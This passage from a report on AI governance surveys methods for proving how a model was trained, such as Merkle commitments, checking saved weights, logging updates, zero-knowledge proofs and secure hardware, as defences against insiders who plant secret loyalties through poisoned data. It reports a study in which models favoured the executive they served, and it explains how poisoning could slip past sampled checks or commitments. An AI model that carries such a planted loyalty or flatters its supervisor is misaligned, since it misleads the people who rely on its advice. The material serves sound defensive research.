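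Agreement between models does not guarantee that their advice is unbiased. Developers may buy training examples from the same contractor, and an insider there could bias several models in the same way. Models can also share a bias that nobody planted. In tests described in *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight frontier models from different laboratories recommended investments for a fictional company. The results of 5,757 trials suggested that models favoured the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, though nobody had told them to. If models tend to please whoever supervises them, a ministry that consults three of them may find that all three recommend what its procurement chief wants.

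### Proving how a company trained a model

A proof of training would connect a finished model to data and code that the company fixed beforehand.

The company first commits to its data. It hashes every training example, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the Merkle root. Publishing the root reveals nothing useful about the data, but changing one example would change the root. To prove later that an example was among a billion, the company needs to show only that example and about 30 intermediate hashes. It can commit to the training code and the starting weights in a similar way.

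The company must then show that it used what it committed to. A verifier could check this by repeating the whole training, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers together. They propose that the company save copies of the weights during training and give them to the verifier with the data. The verifier repeats a few stretches of the training. For the rest, it checks whether each copy is unusually good at predicting the data that the model had supposedly just seen, since models briefly overfit to recent examples. The company also has to fix the starting weights and the order of the data in advance, or it could invent a false history that ends in the same model.

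Choi and colleagues concede that any check that takes much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few examples. This is a serious limitation here because a few hundred examples may be enough to instill a secret loyalty. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the method doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until training is under way. The verifier also sees the company's secrets, so the public has to trust the verifier.

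*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a working system that records every update to a model's weights. Each entry contains a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the data used. The system repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. In tests, it almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning.

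Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the training, but an insider could concentrate it in a few updates. If the system repeats 1% of updates and an insider corrupts k of them, the chance that it repeats at least one corrupted update is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 95% for 300 updates but 1% for a single update. One update may be too little to instil a lasting loyalty, but an insider would want to use as few as possible. A company could respond by repeating every update in the last stages of post-training, which would roughly double the computation needed for those stages.

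Zero-knowledge proofs would give much stronger guarantees. They let a company prove to anyone that it carried out a stated computation correctly, without revealing the data or weights. Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a common, economical kind of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a day of fine-tuning would take nearly three years to prove on the same hardware.

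A company might save work by proving only the training steps that an auditor picks at random. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes a design for this. The company publishes hashes of its intermediate results as it trains, while a device owned by the auditor records the traffic between the company's computers. When the auditor picks a step, the company reruns it and proves that the results match both the hashes and the recorded traffic. The auditor needs the traffic record because a company could otherwise publish consistent hashes for a training run that never happened.

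| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost | What a sceptic must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checking saved weights** (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | As little as 1.3% more computing | A verifier who sees the company's secrets |
| **Recording every update** (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | A disguised program on the company's own machines |
| **Proving every fine-tuning step** (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the original step | The cryptography |
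| **Proving random steps** (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | None | 2–10% of the training budget, by their estimate | The cryptography and the auditor's device |

Leading open models have between several hundred billion and about a trillion parameters, so none of these tests comes close to frontier scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they could have a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around mid-2029. They list 13 unsolved problems and warn that one of them, proving the calculation that determines how each weight should change, could force them to redesign the whole method. Their claim that the method is possible is therefore a well-argued forecast. The design also covers only pre-training, not reinforcement learning, where many insiders would find it easiest to tamper.

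### What secure hardware adds

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot alter the programs it runs. It can sign a statement of which program it ran, and outsiders can check the signature. This is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A foreign ministry would be uncomfortable doing that if the manufacturer answered to the government the ministry feared.

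*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes security features already in Nvidia's H100 chip, including secret keys built in at the factory. These features protect cloud customers who share machines. Protecting against a state that can physically take the chips apart is much harder, and the paper describes the remaining gap as substantial but narrowing. A dishonest AI company would also have physical access to the chips.

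Training a frontier model entirely inside sealed hardware isn't practical yet, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), because developers spread the work over many machines and several kinds of chip, not all of which have a sealed part. Moving the heavy calculations to ordinary chips solves the speed problem, but those chips could return false results, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains. For fine-tuning, *Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes a compromise in which the company trains on ordinary hardware and a sealed processor later recalculates samples that the customer chooses. This makes frequent cheating much easier to catch than a single altered step.

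### An honest proof of a dishonest recipe

Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the company used the data and procedure it had committed to. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". In the drone example, such a proof would detect slanted examples that an engineer or an AI agent added after the company had committed to its data, but not those that a chief executive, the company or its home government had included from the start.

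A company could also prove something about what the data contains. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a publicly known classifier flags less than an agreed share of a random sample of the data. This might catch a dataset full of calls for political violence, but would probably miss slightly slanted procurement advice.

Commitments could still make employees' evidence much stronger, long before anyone can prove a whole training run. Suppose the company had published the Merkle root of its training data, and the manager in the drone case later leaked the slanted examples. A journalist with the intermediate hashes could confirm that those exact examples were in the committed data, so the company couldn't dismiss them as forgeries. An honest company would also benefit, because nobody could produce matching hashes for examples that weren't in the data.

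The chief executive could avoid this by training on the slanted examples but leaving them out of the commitment. The public would have little chance of noticing until proofs of training work at frontier scale. After that, a proof might expose the omission if the examples were left out, and a single employee with a copy could expose them if they were included.
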